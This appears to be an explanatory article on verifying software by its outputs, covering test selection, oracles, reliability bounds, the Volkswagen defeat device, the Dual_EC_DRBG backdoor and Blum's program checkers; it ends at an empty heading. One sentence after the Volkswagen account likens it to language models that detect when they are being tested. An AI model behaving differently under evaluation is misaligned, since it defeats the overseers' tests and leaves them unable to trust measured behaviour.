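# Program result checking: verifying software by its outputs on chosen inputs, and why this is hard for neural networks

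## What checking a program's output can establish

Program result checking means judging software by its outputs. Someone runs the program on a chosen input and either compares the output with an answer worked out beforehand or checks it with a separate calculation that is easier to trust than the program. Schoolchildren do the same when they check a subtraction by adding back the number they took away. The practice is much older than computers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which describes a partial check on multiplication. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Manuel Blum and his colleagues gave the practice a theory when they began to define what a checking program must guarantee.

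### A sorting routine and two ways to check it

A program is a set of instructions that a computer follows to turn an input into an output. For example, a sorting program takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in order from smallest to largest.

That last clause is a rough specification, a statement of which outputs are correct for each input that doesn't depend on the program. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, defines a specification as a relation between inputs and outputs, in effect the set of all acceptable pairs. For sorting, an input list *a* and an output list *b* form an acceptable pair when *b* is a rearrangement of *a* and no item of *b* is larger than the item after it. Many specifications also include a precondition, which is a condition the input must meet. For example, a routine that looks up a number in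 a sorted list need not give a correct answer if the list is out of order.

Now suppose that a tester has only black-box access to the routine, meaning she can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the instructions. Customers of an online service are usually in this position. She can still run a test case. For the input 1, 5, 2, she first writes down the correct output under the specification, which is 1, 2, 5. She then submits the input, and the routine passes if it returns 1, 2, 5. This method requires her to know the right answer, which is easy for three numbers but can be very hard in other cases. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

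She can also write a general check that works on any list without a stored answer. It must confirm that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. Programmers tend to remember to check the order but forget to compare the items, according to Gyurova's MIT thesis, *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms* (2015). In one example from the thesis, a routine receives 1, 5, 2 and returns 1, 2, 4. The output is in order and has the right length, but a memory error has turned the 5 into a 4. The check must count how many times each item occurs, because checking only that every output item appears in the input would accept 1, 2, 2 and 1, 5.

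Checking that the output is in order takes one pass through it. Checking that it contains the same items as the input takes about as much work as sorting the list again, unless the routine also returns each item's original position, in which case one more pass is enough. Either way, the check depends only on the specification and not on how the routine works, so the same check can be used for every sorting program.

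An output check can also miss requirements that the specification leaves out. Some users need a stable sort, which keeps tied items in their original order. For example, if a list of customers is already in alphabetical order, a stable sort by city keeps the customers within each city in alphabetical order. Gyurova points out that a check written for ordinary sorting may not detect when a routine breaks this rule.

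### Three questions that need separate answers

A person who relies on a program may want to know whether a particular output is right, whether the program is right on inputs nobody has tried, or whether it is the program its supplier says it is. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others, as the sorting routine shows.

If a sorting routine returns 1, 2, 5 for 1, 5, 2, the general check confirms that the output is right, but a routine that returns 1, 2, 5 for every input would pass too. Serious software has also worked on some inputs and failed on others. TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, became the default sorting routine in Java and on Android phones, and ran on billions of devices. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order, records their lengths in a small table, and merges stretches along the way to keep the table from overflowing.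 The merging step looked only at the last three lengths in the table. De Gouw and de Boer, whose group set out in 2013 to prove TimSort correct, found that three were not enough. They then built an input with many stretches that were too short, and TimSort crashed on it. A tester picking lists at random would have been unlikely to find such an input.

A fault may also appear only on very large inputs. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes an error in the binary search routine that Bloch had written for Java's standard library. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. To find the middle of a range, the code added the two end positions and divided by two. On lists of about a billion items or more, the sum could exceed the largest number the integer format can hold and wrap round to a negative value. The error was in the Java library for about nine years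 before it broke someone's program. The same error affects mergesort, a sorting method that also works by halving.

A correct program can still return a wrong output because the physical machine running it can make errors. Gyurova worked with processors deliberately run beyond their rated limits, where errors silently corrupt data even when the software has been formally proved correct. In most of the sorting errors she observed, the output failed the part of the check that requires it to contain the same items as the input. If the check itself runs on a working machine, it establishes whether a particular output is correct, which a proof about the program does not fully do.

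Checking outputs also cannot establish which program produced them. Any list of numbers has exactly one correct sorted list, so two correct sorting routines return identical outputs on every input. If a supplier promises mergesort and installs bubblesort, a much slower method, comparing outputs will not expose the switch. Nor will it expose a routine that sorts correctly but also sends a copy of every list to a third party. Identifying the running program takes other evidence, such as attestation, in which trusted hardware typically signs a statement of what software is loaded. Attestation does not show that the software is correct. It could have confirmed that a phone was running the genuine TimSort, even though the genuine version was faulty.

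### Proving the code, or reading it

Result checking has two main alternatives, and both look at the program's text.

In a formal proof, an engineer writes the specification in mathematical logic and then shows, in steps that a machine can verify, that every possible run of the program satisfies it. A proof therefore covers every input, which testing can do only in the rare case where someone can try them all. Such proofs have taken a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that seL4, an operating-system kernel with a complete proof, has 8,700 lines of program and around 165,000 lines of proof. Adding a single feature later took about a person-year of re-proving. Proving the repaired merging step in TimSort correct took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them done by hand.

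*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* compares two ways of verifying one component of a compiler, the kind of program that translates source code into machine instructions. The component is about 1,000 lines long. Proving it correct took roughly 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year of expert work. The alternative leaves the component unproved and has it produce evidence for each translation, which a separate checker then examines. This took only 200 extra lines and three person-weeks, but it establishes less. It covers only the runs that actually happen, and when a check fails, the user gets a warning but no correct output.

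Artificial intelligence is making programs easier to prove correct, though how much easier is disputed. Language models are good at proposing proofs, and these don't have to be taken on trust, because a conventional program checks every step and rejects a bad proof. Donaldson, who spent years on formal methods before turning to testing because proofs would not scale, considers the models of late 2025 a major advance. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of more than thirty algorithms, produced by an AI agent under human supervision. There is less evidence for whole systems. *PROMISE* (2026) describes current methods as far from able to handle large verification projects. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that a proof on the scale of seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in fees. That estimate multiplies an average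 price per benchmark problem by the number of statements to prove, so it assumes that an agent could prove them all. If it could, the fees might be small compared with the cost of years of work by an expert team.

Even if proofs were easier to produce, they would still have two weaknesses. First, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Gyurova found published examples for proof tools in which the specification of sorting checks which values occur but not how often, so a routine that turned 1, 5, 5 into 1, 1, 5 would satisfy it. Second, a proof relies on assumptions about the machine. In *Programming Pearls*, a well-known programming book, Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and then tested it, yet it contains the same error that Bloch describes in his own binary search. The proof assumed that the computed midpoint is an ordinary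 average, which is false when the integers overflow.

Code inspection requires only that a person read the program or that a tool scan it for known kinds of mistake. It can find things that no output reveals, such as an instruction in a sorting program that sends a copy of the list elsewhere, but it is impossible with only black-box access to the program. It also depends on the reader noticing the mistake, and the faulty midpoint line in binary search went unnoticed in print for two decades. Bloch concluded that careful design, testing, proof and code review all help but that none is sufficient alone, and the history of these sorting and searching routines supports his conclusion.

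### Programs whose behaviour comes from training

A neural network is also a program, but a person writes only part of it. That part is a fixed arithmetic procedure that multiplies the input numbers by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing any negative result with zero, and passes the results to the next round of the same steps. The weights determine what the network computes.

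A network small enough to follow by hand can sort two numbers, *a* and *b*. It first computes

*u* = max(0, *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*)

and then returns *a* − *u* followed by *b* + *u*. With the weights *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1, the input 5, 2 gives *u* = 3 and the output 2, 5, which is correct. The input 2, 5 gives *u* = 0 and comes back unchanged, which is also correct. Now change *w*₁ to 0.9 and leave everything else alone. The input 2, 5 still comes back as 2, 5. The input 5, 2 gives *u* = 2.5 and the output 2.5, 4.5: in order, but with the wrong items. Not one line of the procedure has changed.

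Nobody chooses a real network's weights by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and runs the network on examples with known answers. It measures how far the outputs are from those answers, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle many times. The examples take the place of a specification, but they cover only some inputs. If every training example for the little network above had its smaller number first, nothing in training would correct the 0.9.

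Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work on this principle with billions of weights. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Donaldson observes that each next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens, and he and his colleagues hope to prove that the software running these models computes that function faithfully. Their proof would show that the arithmetic is right for the given weights, but not that the resulting sentence is true or is what the user needed, for which there is usually no written specification. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* lists the certification of machine-learning models among its open problems because the specifications for many of their tasks are imprecise or incomplete.

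When a task has a specification, a neural network's output can be checked in the same way as a conventional program's, without knowing how the network works. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) asked seven language models to sort lists of 2 to 256 items and scored order and faithfulness to the input separately. On the simplest lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.998 out of 1 for order but 0.912 for faithfulness, because it dropped some items and added others. The best model overall, o3-mini, often converted number words to numerals when asked to sort them alphabetically, and returned the numerals in order. These models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

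Most tasks people give a language model, such as summarizing a letter, have no quick check for correctness like the two-part check for sorting. A reader also can't search billions of weights for the step that fails on unusual inputs, as she could search the TimSort source code. Matching code doesn't show that two networks are the same either, because they can behave quite differently if their weights differ.

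## Choosing test inputs and knowing the right answers

A black-box tester has to choose which inputs to try and have a way to tell whether each output is correct. Computer scientists began to study both problems in earnest in the 1970s. A statistical formula gives the confidence that a run of passed tests justifies, and its results are discouraging for software on which lives depend.

### Picking a few inputs out of very many

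A well-known exercise is to test a program that reads three whole numbers and reports whether they could be the sides of a triangle. If each number is 32 bits long, there are 2⁹⁶ possible inputs. A machine testing a billion inputs per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all.

Glenford Myers described a way to choose test inputs in *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook first published in 1979. The tester reads the specification and divides the inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups the program should handle the same way. She then tries one member of each class. If an order form accepts between 1 and 999 items, the classes are the counts from 1 to 999, the counts below 1 and the counts above 999, so she might try 50, −7 and 1,200. Each test should contain only one invalid value, because a program given an unknown type of book and a quantity of zero may reject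 the book type and never check the quantity. For a simplified version of one Fortran statement, the book identifies 40 classes and covers them with 18 tests.

The method assumes that if the program is right on one member of a class, it is right on all of them. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, calls this a uniformity hypothesis. The assumption is about the program, but the tester usually gets her classes from the specification, and the program may not treat all members of a class alike. For the triangle program, she might pick 3, 4, 5 as a valid triangle and 1, 2, 4 as an impossible one, since the two short sides are too short to meet. Suppose the programmer has typed A + B ≥ C instead of A + B > C. The program passes both tests, but it also accepts 1, 2, 3, which is a flat line. The tester had put 1, 2, 3 in the same class as 1, 2, 4, so she missed the fault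 by testing only 1, 2, 4.

Myers's remedy was boundary-value analysis, in which the tester tries values at the edges of each class and just beyond them. For the order form, these are 0, 1, 999 and 1,000. For the triangle program, they include the side lengths 1, 2 and 3, which expose the mistake. This works well because programmers are often off by one at an edge, but the tester can only try the edges she knows about. For example, a specification of searching need not mention the list length at which Bloch's binary search failed.

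Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for conditions under which testing could show their absence. They studied selection criteria, which are rules for which sets of inputs make an adequate test. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes on every set that satisfies it or fails on every such set. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one set that satisfies the criterion exposes the error.

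If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passes such a set but has an error. Because the criterion is valid, the program must fail on some other set that satisfies it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program must then fail on every set that satisfies it, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

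It is hard to know whether a criterion has both properties. Suppose a routine for absolute values, which should turn −8 into 8 and leave 8 alone, has a fault that makes it return every number unchanged. The criterion "any two positive numbers" is reliable, since every such pair passes, but it isn't valid. "Any two numbers" is valid but not reliable, since 3 and 5 pass while 3 and −8 fail. "One positive and one negative number" is both. Suppose instead that the routine is correct except on −2,147,483,648, the lowest number in the usual 32-bit format. The highest is 2,147,483,647, so the correct answer doesn't fit and the routine returns a negative number. For this version, "one positive and one negative number" is no longer reliable, because a pair fails only if it includes that lowest number. The tester would need to know what faults the program might have before she could trust her criterion.

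Bougé therefore treats testing with such a criterion as a special case of proof. Someone must first prove that the criterion is good enough, and then a machine can complete the proof by running the tests. A tester with black-box access usually can't prove that the criterion is good enough. But one wrong output is enough to show that the program is wrong, even without any theory about the criterion.

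### Choosing at random

A tester can also choose inputs at random. Myers (2012), in the third edition of *The Art of Software Testing*, ranks this as the least effective method. Duran and Ntafos (1984) viewed it more favourably in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, which compared it with partition testing, meaning any scheme that takes at least one input from each class. Their simulations suggested that random testing may often be more cost-effective, and they found it useful in experiments with real programs.

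A calculation shows how both views can be right. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs in two classes, one with 990 members and one with 10, and that it fails on 5 of the 10. One test from each class finds a failure half the time, while two tests picked at random from all the inputs find one about 1 percent of the time. If the classes instead have 900 and 100 members, and the program fails on 90 of the 900 and none of the 100, one test from each class finds a failure 10 percent of the time, and two random tests do so 17 percent of the time. Classes help if the tester has guessed where the faults are and can hurt if she has guessed wrong. Later researchers proved that, under certain conditions, giving each class a share of the tests in proportion to its size is the only way of using classes that beats random testing wherever the faults lie.

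Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish finding failures from judging how far a program can be trusted, two aims that testers often mix. A tester looking for failures should concentrate on the parts of the program she suspects, but to judge how far she can trust it, she needs inputs that represent its use. For this second aim, the great advantage of random testing is that it allows a statistical estimate. Testing only the hardest cases she can think of may find more bugs, but it gives her no simple way to calculate a failure rate.

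### When nobody knows the right answer

Every method so far assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong output. William Howden introduced the term test oracle in 1978 for whatever lets her do this, such as a table of correct answers, a trusted older program or a human expert. Some failures, such as crashes, hardly need an oracle because they are wrong under almost any specification. Fuzzing tools use this fact by feeding programs many strange inputs and waiting for a crash.

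For other failures, testers may have no oracle. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if determining its correct output is impossible or takes an impractical amount of work. Such programs are common because people often write a program to find an answer they don't have, as when they simulate the stresses in a new bridge. Testers have several ways to manage without a full oracle, though each misses some errors.

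One way to check a program's answers is to write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs, which testers now call differential testing. Suppose two teams write routines that count the days between two dates. For 1 February to 1 March 1900, the first routine returns 28 and the second returns 29. At least one must be wrong, and a calendar shows that it is the second. The second team forgot that 1900 was not a leap year. If both teams had forgotten, both routines would have returned 29 and the test would have passed.

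Programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reviews an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.0007 of the inputs. If two versions with that failure rate failed independently, they would fail together about once in two million inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level because the versions failed together much more often than it predicts. Butler and Finelli contrast this with hardware, where engineers can isolate two processors in separate boxes with separate power supplies. Programming errors come from human reasoning, which can't be isolated in this way. Agreement between two programs is still evidence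 that they are right, but multiplying their failure rates together greatly exaggerates its strength.

A tester can also look for a relation that must hold between a program's own answers, known as a metamorphic relation. For example, sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every angle *x*, measured in radians. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.5 can still run a sine routine on 0.5 and on π − 0.5, which is about 2.6416. A correct routine returns about 0.4794 both times. A routine that computed the cosine by mistake would return 0.8776 and −0.8776, and the test would catch it. A routine that doubled every sine would pass, so testers normally combine several relations. Metamorphic relations also work where no formula exists. Adding a condition to a search query should never produce more results, and a tester can check this without knowing how many results are correct. Researchers have since used metamorphic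 relations on neural networks as well.

A known-answer test compares a program's output with an answer that an authority has worked out in advance. Official validation of cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt and sign data, relies heavily on these tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes algorithms in enough detail that each input has exactly one correct output. A testing laboratory supplies inputs and compares the module's outputs with the correct ones. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns any message into 256 bits, and its output for the message "abc" begins ba7816bf in hexadecimal. A program that gets even one intermediate step wrong will almost certainly return something else.

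Tests with known answers work unusually well in cryptography because these algorithms mix their inputs so thoroughly that most programming mistakes make nearly every output wrong. Such tests are less likely to reveal faults that affect only rare inputs, like the division fault that users found in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994.

### How much a run of passes shows

How unreliable could a program still be if it has passed all *n* of its tests? We can describe its unreliability with a failure rate, even though software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain that a program is either right or wrong on a given input, and the randomness comes from the world that supplies the inputs.

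Let *p* be the chance that the program fails on an input drawn at random from those it meets in use. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it passes all *n* with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the failure rate at which a perfect record would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening. She therefore sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and takes logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

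*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 passes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 passes, it is about 0.1 percent. Higher confidence requires more tests, and a bound of 1 percent at 99 percent confidence takes 459 passes. The bound never reaches zero, which fits Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

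The bound means that if the failure rate were above 3/*n*, the program would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all *n* tests. This is different from saying that the failure rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 3/*n*. To calculate that chance, the tester has to specify how likely she considered each failure rate before testing. If she considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, she gets almost the same bound.

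The calculation also depends on how she tests. The inputs must be independent, so running one input 300 times through a program that always gives the same answer counts as a single test. The inputs must also come from the same distribution as those in real use, because the bound applies only to the distribution she sampled. Testing a search routine on a thousand short lists won't reveal that it fails on very long ones. The oracle must catch every failure, and the program must stay the same, since a repair may introduce new errors. In practice, matching real use is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the tester has to predict what users will do.

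### One failure in a billion

To show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails on at most one input in a billion, a tester needs to run three billion tests without a failure. This takes about 35 days if each test, including the check on the answer, takes a millisecond, and 95 years if each takes a second.

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a much stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A flight-control program may take in ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so the failure rate per input can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that only just met the requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with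 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement takes three times as long, with no failures during the test.

Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One was to plot how quickly a program's failure rate falls as developers repair the faults that testing exposes, and extend the line. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last would be so rare that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years.

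Building the system from several separately written versions that vote on each output doesn't avoid the problem either. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Engineers could then measure each version separately with a practical number of tests. But Knight and Leveson's results are evidence against independence, and without it engineers have to measure joint failures directly. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, so engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one.

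Faster testing is a more promising answer. Butler and Finelli accept that a system with few inputs could be tested quickly enough. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure falls to about 16 months. They thought this irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Computers are much faster now. If engineers could simulate 10,000 copies of a flight-control program at a thousand times real speed, 10 billion hours would take about six weeks. They would still need an automatic oracle for every output, and simulated weather, pilots and sensor faults that match real flights closely enough to include conditions that arise only once in a billion missions. Nobody has enough flight records to confirm such a match. So Butler and Finelli's conclusion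 still seems right for these systems, although running time is no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest.

### Software that detected its test

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the program behaves the same way in the test as in use, which was not true of the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation of the Clean Air Act. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted harmful nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA,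 California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of cars at nearly half a million and adds that, according to EPA, Volkswagen had admitted installing the software.

The software could detect the test because the test was standardized. A laboratory puts the car on rollers and drives it through a published sequence of speeds. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the notice, which lists steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signals the software used. For example, if the wheels are turning at highway speed but the steering wheel isn't moving, the car is probably on rollers.

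More laboratory tests would not have helped. The software could distinguish laboratory conditions from ordinary driving, so a thousand passes would have given a very low upper bound on the failure rate in laboratories and no bound on the failure rate on roads. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and measuring the exhaust on real journeys, in effect drawing their test inputs from ordinary use. Language models that can detect when they are being tested raise the same difficulty.

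A fixed test puts every manufacturer under the same conditions and lets other laboratories repeat the result. But anyone who builds a product to pass it knows the inputs in advance. A tester who suspects deliberate cheating needs inputs that the program can't distinguish from ordinary ones. Such inputs are much harder to arrange for a car on rollers than for a sorting routine, which receives only a list.

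### A correct program for a suspect standard

Volkswagen's software behaved differently outside the test, but a program can also be unsafe even if it does exactly what its specification requires on every input. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the unpredictable numbers from which cryptographic programs make their secret keys. Like other generators of its kind, it computes its output from a secret starting value by fixed rules, which makes known-answer tests possible. The tester sets the starting value and compares the output with the published answer. An implementation that follows the standard passes every time.

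The weakness is in the rules themselves. The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number *s* means adding *s* copies of it. This is quick, but working backwards from the result to *s* is infeasible. The standard fixed two points, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* with a few bits removed, and uses the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

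In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed out what would follow if someone knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. With the smallest curve in the standard, the generator removes 16 bits, so that person could take one output, try all 65,536 ways of restoring them, and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. A few more bytes of output show which of the 65,536 guesses was right. From then on, the person could predict every number that the generator produced, and so could work out keys made from those numbers.

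Whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have picked *Q* first, chosen *d*, and computed *P* from them. The standard did not explain where its points came from. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the US National Security Agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, and people suspected this generator. NIST advised against using it that month, and in April 2014 announced its removal from the recommendations. Nobody has publicly shown that the agency knows *d*.

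No black-box test could settle that question. For the curves in the standard, a suitable *d* always exists, and the only uncertainty is whether anyone knows it. The generator produces the same outputs either way, so a second implementation would match the first, and any number of further known-answer tests would pass. A cautious buyer needed evidence of how the two points had been chosen, such as a public procedure that would have kept anyone from knowing *d*.

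## Checking each output as it is produced

Testing a program on sampled inputs can't rule out a fault that appears only on rare inputs. In 1988 Manuel Blum proposed checking only whether the output a program has just returned is correct for the input the user cares about. The user then doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how thoroughly anyone tested it. But she has to run a check every time she uses the program, and a pass doesn't show that the program will be correct on the next input.

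### Blum's definition

Blum and Sampath Kannan published the definition of a program checker in 1989 and a fuller version in 1995. Kompella and Adleman quote the 1989 definition in full in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (1991). A program checker is an algorithm designed for one computational problem, such as sorting a list or multiplying matrices. It receives a program *P* for that problem, an input *x*, and a whole number *k* that sets the level of confidence. It may run *P* on *x* and on other inputs, and it may make random choices, before it outputs either CORRECT or BUGGY.

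The checker must meet two conditions for every program *P* that always halts, every input *x* and every *k*. If *P* is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If *P*'s output on *x* is wrong, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. With *k* = 20, the chance of a mistake is at most about one in a million. This bound holds for any input users submit, because the chance comes entirely from the checker's own random choices. The 3/*n* bound from testing holds only for inputs like those the tester sampled.

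Neither condition covers a program that is right on *x* but wrong on some other input. The checker may then output either CORRECT, which is true of the output, or BUGGY, which is true of the program. A user who sees BUGGY therefore has strong evidence of a fault somewhere in the program, but can't be sure that this output is wrong.

The conditions cover every program, including one whose author wants to deceive the user and has read the checker's code. The author still can't predict the checker's random choices. The program also can't behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's software did, because with a checker every use is also a test. However, the definition assumes that *P* always returns the same output for the same input. A program that keeps a record of earlier inputs can defeat some checkers that run it several times.

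A user could meet both conditions by comparing the program's outputs with those of a second program that she knows to be correct, but then she wouldn't need the first one. Running the same program twice would repeat its programming errors. Blum therefore required a checker to be fast. If the quickest program for the problem takes *T*(*n*) steps on an input of size *n*, the checker's own work, not counting its runs of *P*, must be a vanishing fraction of *T*(*n*) as *n* grows. This limits the time spent on checking and prevents the checker from simply solving the problem again, which makes it less likely to contain the same mistake as the program.

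### Checking a matrix product with coin tosses

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, devised one of the best-known fast checks in the 1970s, before Blum's definition. It checks matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns by the textbook method takes *n*³ multiplications of ordinary numbers.

Suppose a program receives two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C*, which should equal *AB*. The checker generates a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones, then computes *Br*, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes *n*² multiplications, so the whole trial takes 3*n*². If *C* is correct, *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, so if they differ, *C* is wrong.

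For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program instead returns *C* with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (6, 8), *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), so the checker finds the error. It also finds the error if *r* is (1, 1), which gives (41, 93) and (41, 94). The two results agree if *r* is (1, 0) or (0, 0), so the checker misses the error for two of the four equally likely columns.

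No wrong product is more likely to pass than this one. Let *D* = *AB* − *C* be the matrix of errors. The checker accepts *C* only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. If *C* is wrong, some row of *D* has a nonzero entry *d*, say in position *j*. Suppose the checker has tossed every coin except the one for position *j*. That row's entry in *Dr* will be some number *s* if the last coin gives 0, and *s* + *d* if it gives 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one result of the toss exposes the error. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2, and *k* trials with fresh coins with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

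For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, while the textbook method takes a billion. The checker must toss the coins after the program has returned *C*. If the program's author knew that *r* would be (1, 1), the program could return 42 and 51 instead of the correct 43 and 50 in the bottom row of the example, and the check would pass because both pairs add up to 93.

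### Checking whether two graphs are the same

Unlike Freivalds's test, which never runs the program again, Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism does so many times. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can make its lines match those of the other exactly. For example, the chain 1–2–3–4 becomes the chain 2–4–1–3 if 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 3. No known method always settles the question in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the number of points, but the checker itself takes only polynomial time, not counting the program's runs.

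Suppose the program returns "yes" for graphs *G* and *H*. The checker uses the program to find a relabelling. It attaches a distinctive extra piece to the first point of *G* and an identical piece to some point of *H*, and runs the program on the altered graphs. If the program returns "no", the checker moves the piece on *H* to another point. Once the program returns "yes", the checker leaves both pieces in place and repeats this for each remaining point of *G*, using a different piece each time. For graphs with *n* points, this takes at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 runs. The checker then compares the graphs line by line under the relabelling. If they match, they are certainly isomorphic, even if the program answered by luck. If they don't match, or if the program returned "no" for every candidate point, at least one of its answers was wrong and the checker outputs BUGGY.

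If the program returns "no", the checker has no relabelling to build, so it tosses a coin to choose *G* or *H* and randomly shuffles the labels on a copy of the chosen graph. It then runs the program on *G* and the copy. If the graphs really are different, a correct program returns "yes" for every copy of *G* and "no" for every copy of *H*.

Now suppose the "no" was wrong, as it would be for the two chains above. Shuffling the labels of 1–2–3–4 might produce 3–1–4–2, but shuffling those of 2–4–1–3 is equally likely to produce the same chain. The copy therefore contains no information about the coin flip, and the program's answer matches the flip only half the time. The program passes *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Keeping a record of earlier rounds doesn't help, since they contain no information about the next flip either.

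This method comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power tests the claims of a more powerful prover. Blum's setting is more restrictive because the prover is the program being checked, which accepts only questions about graph isomorphism.

Kompella and Adleman designed a checker of this kind for programs that find the remainder when *aᵇ* is divided by *m*, a calculation that many encryption systems use. It relies on the rule that *aᵇ* × *aᶠ* = *aᵇ⁺ᶠ*. For example, suppose the program returns 9 as the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 11, when the correct answer is 10. The checker picks a random exponent, say 3, and runs the program on 2³ and 2⁸, for which it returns the correct remainders 8 and 3. But 9 × 8 = 72 leaves a remainder of 6 rather than 3, which exposes the error. The check works only if the program is right for most exponents, so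 the checker first tests this in stages. A program that stores earlier inputs could still pass with a wrong answer. After receiving the exponents 5 and 3, it could detect that 8 is their sum and return 6, which matches the remainder of 9 × 8.

This checker is fast by Blum's definition, which compares only rates of growth, but slow at the sizes people use. Its own work grows with the logarithm of the number of digits in the exponent, while the work of direct calculation grows with the number of digits. But for an exponent of 2,048 bits and *k* = 20, the listed steps take roughly 30,000 multiplications and thousands of runs of the program, while calculating the power directly takes about 3,000 multiplications.

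### Programs that supply their own evidence

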